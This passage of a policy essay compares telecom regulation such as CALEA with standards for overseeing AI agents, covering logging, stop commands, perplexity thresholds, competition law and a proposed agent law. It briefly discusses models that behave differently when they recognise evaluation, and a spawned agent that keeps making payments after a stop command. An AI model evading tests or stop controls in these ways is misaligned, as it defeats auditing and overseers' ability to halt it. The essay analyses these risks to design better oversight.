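Unlike phones, agents mostly do not have to work together. Roberts and Ziosi explain that companies readily adopt standards that connect their products, but usually need outside pressure to adopt standards that protect other people. They note that AI is "not like a rail gauge", and interviewees said OpenAI was largely absent from standards bodies. However, phone calls work without integrity protection or wiretapping, the telecom features that most resemble agent oversight, and the need to connect did not bring those features into use. This difference between phones and agents therefore weakens a comparison with calling standards much more than one with wiretapping standards.

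An agent may behave differently because someone is testing it, which a phone normally does not do. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects models to become more aware of evaluation and current auditing methods to get worse. Laboratory results will therefore become weaker evidence of how an agent chooses to act in service. They remain good evidence about a payment tool that refuses forbidden calls, because an agent that recognises the test still has to get past the tool. Testers should still try hard to get around the check, since a capable agent might do the same.

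Models also change much faster than network equipment. Interviewees warned Roberts and Ziosi that a certificate for a language model could lose its value soon after a company obtained it. If a company replaced its model every four months, it would use nine models during a 36-month standards project. A clause about the first model's behaviour might be useless by the end of the project, but one about the payment tool could still apply. However, fast updates make a faulty stop command easier to fix.

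Telecom carriers are few and licensed, and this is the hardest difference from AI agents to overcome. The FCC knew which companies had missed its emergency-call deadline. No regulator has a complete list of companies running agents, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and build an agent that follows no standard. Rules could instead apply to the services agents need, such as banks, which are licensed and could refuse payments from agents without a valid credential. This would not stop an agent that breaks into systems.

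Outsiders can also see less of what AI companies do. Researchers tested 5G networks with ordinary SIM cards, but ordinary customer access doesn't let them study a company's internal agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Standards for internal agents would therefore depend more on inspectors who can see confidential evidence, and the public would have to trust their conclusions.

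Agents are easier to govern in one respect, because only a few companies supply the strongest models. Those companies could change the defaults for a large share of agents, much as browser makers changed the incentives for websites. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that one company's refusal to cooperate could still endanger the public. Such a refusal is a serious problem when a model could help with a biological attack, but a default that reached 90% of companies would still prevent a lot of fraud involving invoice agents.

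### The dispute over perplexity

Developers already disagree about a common measure for AI. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed an "industry standard" with a first limit on development that companies would not cross until they could monitor AI better. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later rounds of training. This would not be a runtime requirement, but the dispute shows how hard it is to agree on a threshold for models.

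A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is eᴸ, and lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

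Davidmanheim objects that loss per token depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.92. If the other divides it into 180, its model's loss per token is 0.67, and the model appears to have crossed the limit. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a fixed limit than they are.

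Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki's article in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called the article valuable and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that limiting loss has serious drawbacks. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures are not comparable. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good results. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index in Kaplan's post. If companies capped only loss, they might expand reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

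An independent organisation could solve part of the problem by keeping a secret test text and measuring loss per character, but it could not stop companies from improving models in ways the measure misses. Pachocki also proposes using other measurements, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. But two companies that both want some kind of limit have not yet agreed on how to compare a single number, so a larger committee is unlikely to agree soon on a pass mark for an agent's behaviour.

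Competition law may make agreement harder still. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief, called for companies to slow improvements in AI capabilities. That month, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Agreeing on what to record in a log carries much less legal risk of this kind than agreeing on how capable a product may be. A standards body's open procedures may reduce the risk, but a limit set by law would be safer for companies than one they negotiated privately.

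### Six predictions

The telecom record supports several predictions that events could prove wrong.

By the end of 2028, a formal standards body or the IETF will have published a mandatory format for identifying agents or logging their tool calls, but none will have published a mandatory time limit for stopping an agent. The formats will come first because tools need a common way to recognise agents and engineers already use logs to find faults, while a stop function does little to help sell a product.

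At the end of 2027, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) will still recommend but not require that applications ask a person to confirm a payment. Making a feature optional is an easy compromise, and the protocol's maintainers work for companies that sell AI products.

Companies will protect their own money first. Mobile operators left integrity protection off partly because customers bore most of the harm. A company that pays a false invoice loses its own money, so it has a better reason to keep an approval step on. By the end of 2028, surveys of working agents should find approval steps more often for large payments than for decisions that mainly affect outsiders, such as rejecting job applicants, unless a law requires approval steps for those decisions. If they are equally common for both, the view of companies' incentives drawn from the telecom comparison is wrong.

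**Formal standards will not include pass marks for agents' behaviour before 2030.** Companies will publish their own figures instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes reporting how well people oversee agents' actions. The prediction would be wrong if a formal standard set a minimum accuracy for monitors and two independent laboratories using it reached the same verdict on the same product.

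**Europe's oversight standard will arrive late.** The European Commission will not cite prEN 18229-1, the draft on logging and human oversight, in the Official Journal before June 2027. The standards bodies have already missed one deadline, and the Commission can cite the standard only after they publish it. Companies would then have less than six months between the citation and the start of the AI Act's duties.

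**Security tests will lag behind functional tests.** The first formal standard to require a stop command will include tests of whether the command works, but not of whether an intruder can misuse it. In telecoms, security tests for interception came decades after the first interception standard. This prediction is wrong if the first edition also requires testing with commands from unauthorised people.

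### A law modelled on CALEA

Some of these predictions could fail because legislators act. The best-known proposal in late 2026 is Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a US law for developers of frontier models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
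- mandatory tests by government agencies or testers they license, with government power to block dangerous models;
- outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access that employees have;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve its successors;
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days that would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". An auditor could easily count the days, but two auditors might disagree about which models qualify. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports letting the government block models, but thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that outside monitoring works in banking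 because regulators can impose serious penalties.

A June review by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in a framework proposed by OpenAI, which was detailed on how federal law would override state law but much less so on measurement methods, thresholds and who would assess companies. CALEA had the same problem, as the long dispute over "origin" and "termination" showed.

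Amodei's proposal covers companies that build frontier models, so it would do little about an ordinary company whose invoice agent pays the wrong supplier. A separate law could use CALEA's structure and correct its main faults.

| Part | Under CALEA | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Four outcomes, some of them vague | Identify agents, log actions, hold listed actions for approval, stop agents, and secure these controls |
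| Safe harbour | Any publicly available industry standard | Free standards from recognised bodies |
| Deficiency petition | Open to anyone, but the main dispute lasted four years | Open to anyone, with a deadline for a decision |
| Tests | No duty to prove continually that wiretaps worked | Dated versions, repeated on live systems |
| Starting date | Repeatedly extended | Fixed, even if the standard is late |

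Suppose the law requires any company whose agents make payments to be able to stop them before losses exceed a set amount. An industry standard requires the company to cancel an agent's credentials within ten seconds and sets out a test. A year later, a researcher shows that a second agent, started by the first, can keep paying after the stop command, and petitions the regulator. The regulator must explain what the standard lacks and compare the cost of possible remedies, as the court required in the CALEA case. The standards body then adds a test with two agents. Companies get six months to pass it, after which meeting the old version no longer protects them from a fine.

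The safe harbour should protect companies from the regulator's fines but not from claims by people the agent has harmed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and agrees with him. Mueller and Yoo take the compatible view that following a standard can be evidence of reasonable care without deciding the case. Full protection would encourage more companies to adopt the standard, but would give them less reason to fix a danger the standard missed.

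Mueller and Yoo doubt that legal targets for outcomes suit AI, because its risks are harder to measure than air pollution. That is a good objection to a legal limit on "harmful behaviour", but not to a limit on how long an agent may keep making payments after a stop command. The narrower limit would still not cover harm that an agent caused through permitted actions.

The weakest part of the design is that there might be no one to press for a better standard. The FBI wanted wiretaps to work, so it challenged the industry's text for years. Banks and insurers may challenge the rules for payments in the same way, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by an agent may never learn why. Public funding for consumer and workers' groups, along the lines Mueller and Yoo suggest, would help them find faults and file petitions. The standard should also be free to read. Mueller and Yoo note that ISO/IEC's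 AI management standard costs 199 Swiss francs.

A law for agents should not copy the access that CALEA gives the authorities, because Salt Typhoon exposed the danger of that access. The company would keep the stop command and the logs, and investigators would need ordinary legal authority to obtain records.

The cost to small companies is a reasonable concern. An agent's supplier could test the product once for all its customers, so each company would only have to confirm its own settings and run a short check on the live system. A law could also exempt agents that only search or draft text.

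Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor quoted by Stanton, expects President Trump to veto AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on safety. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated one existing bipartisan bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, according to LawAI. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, which would let a state try a law for agents before Congress agreed on one.
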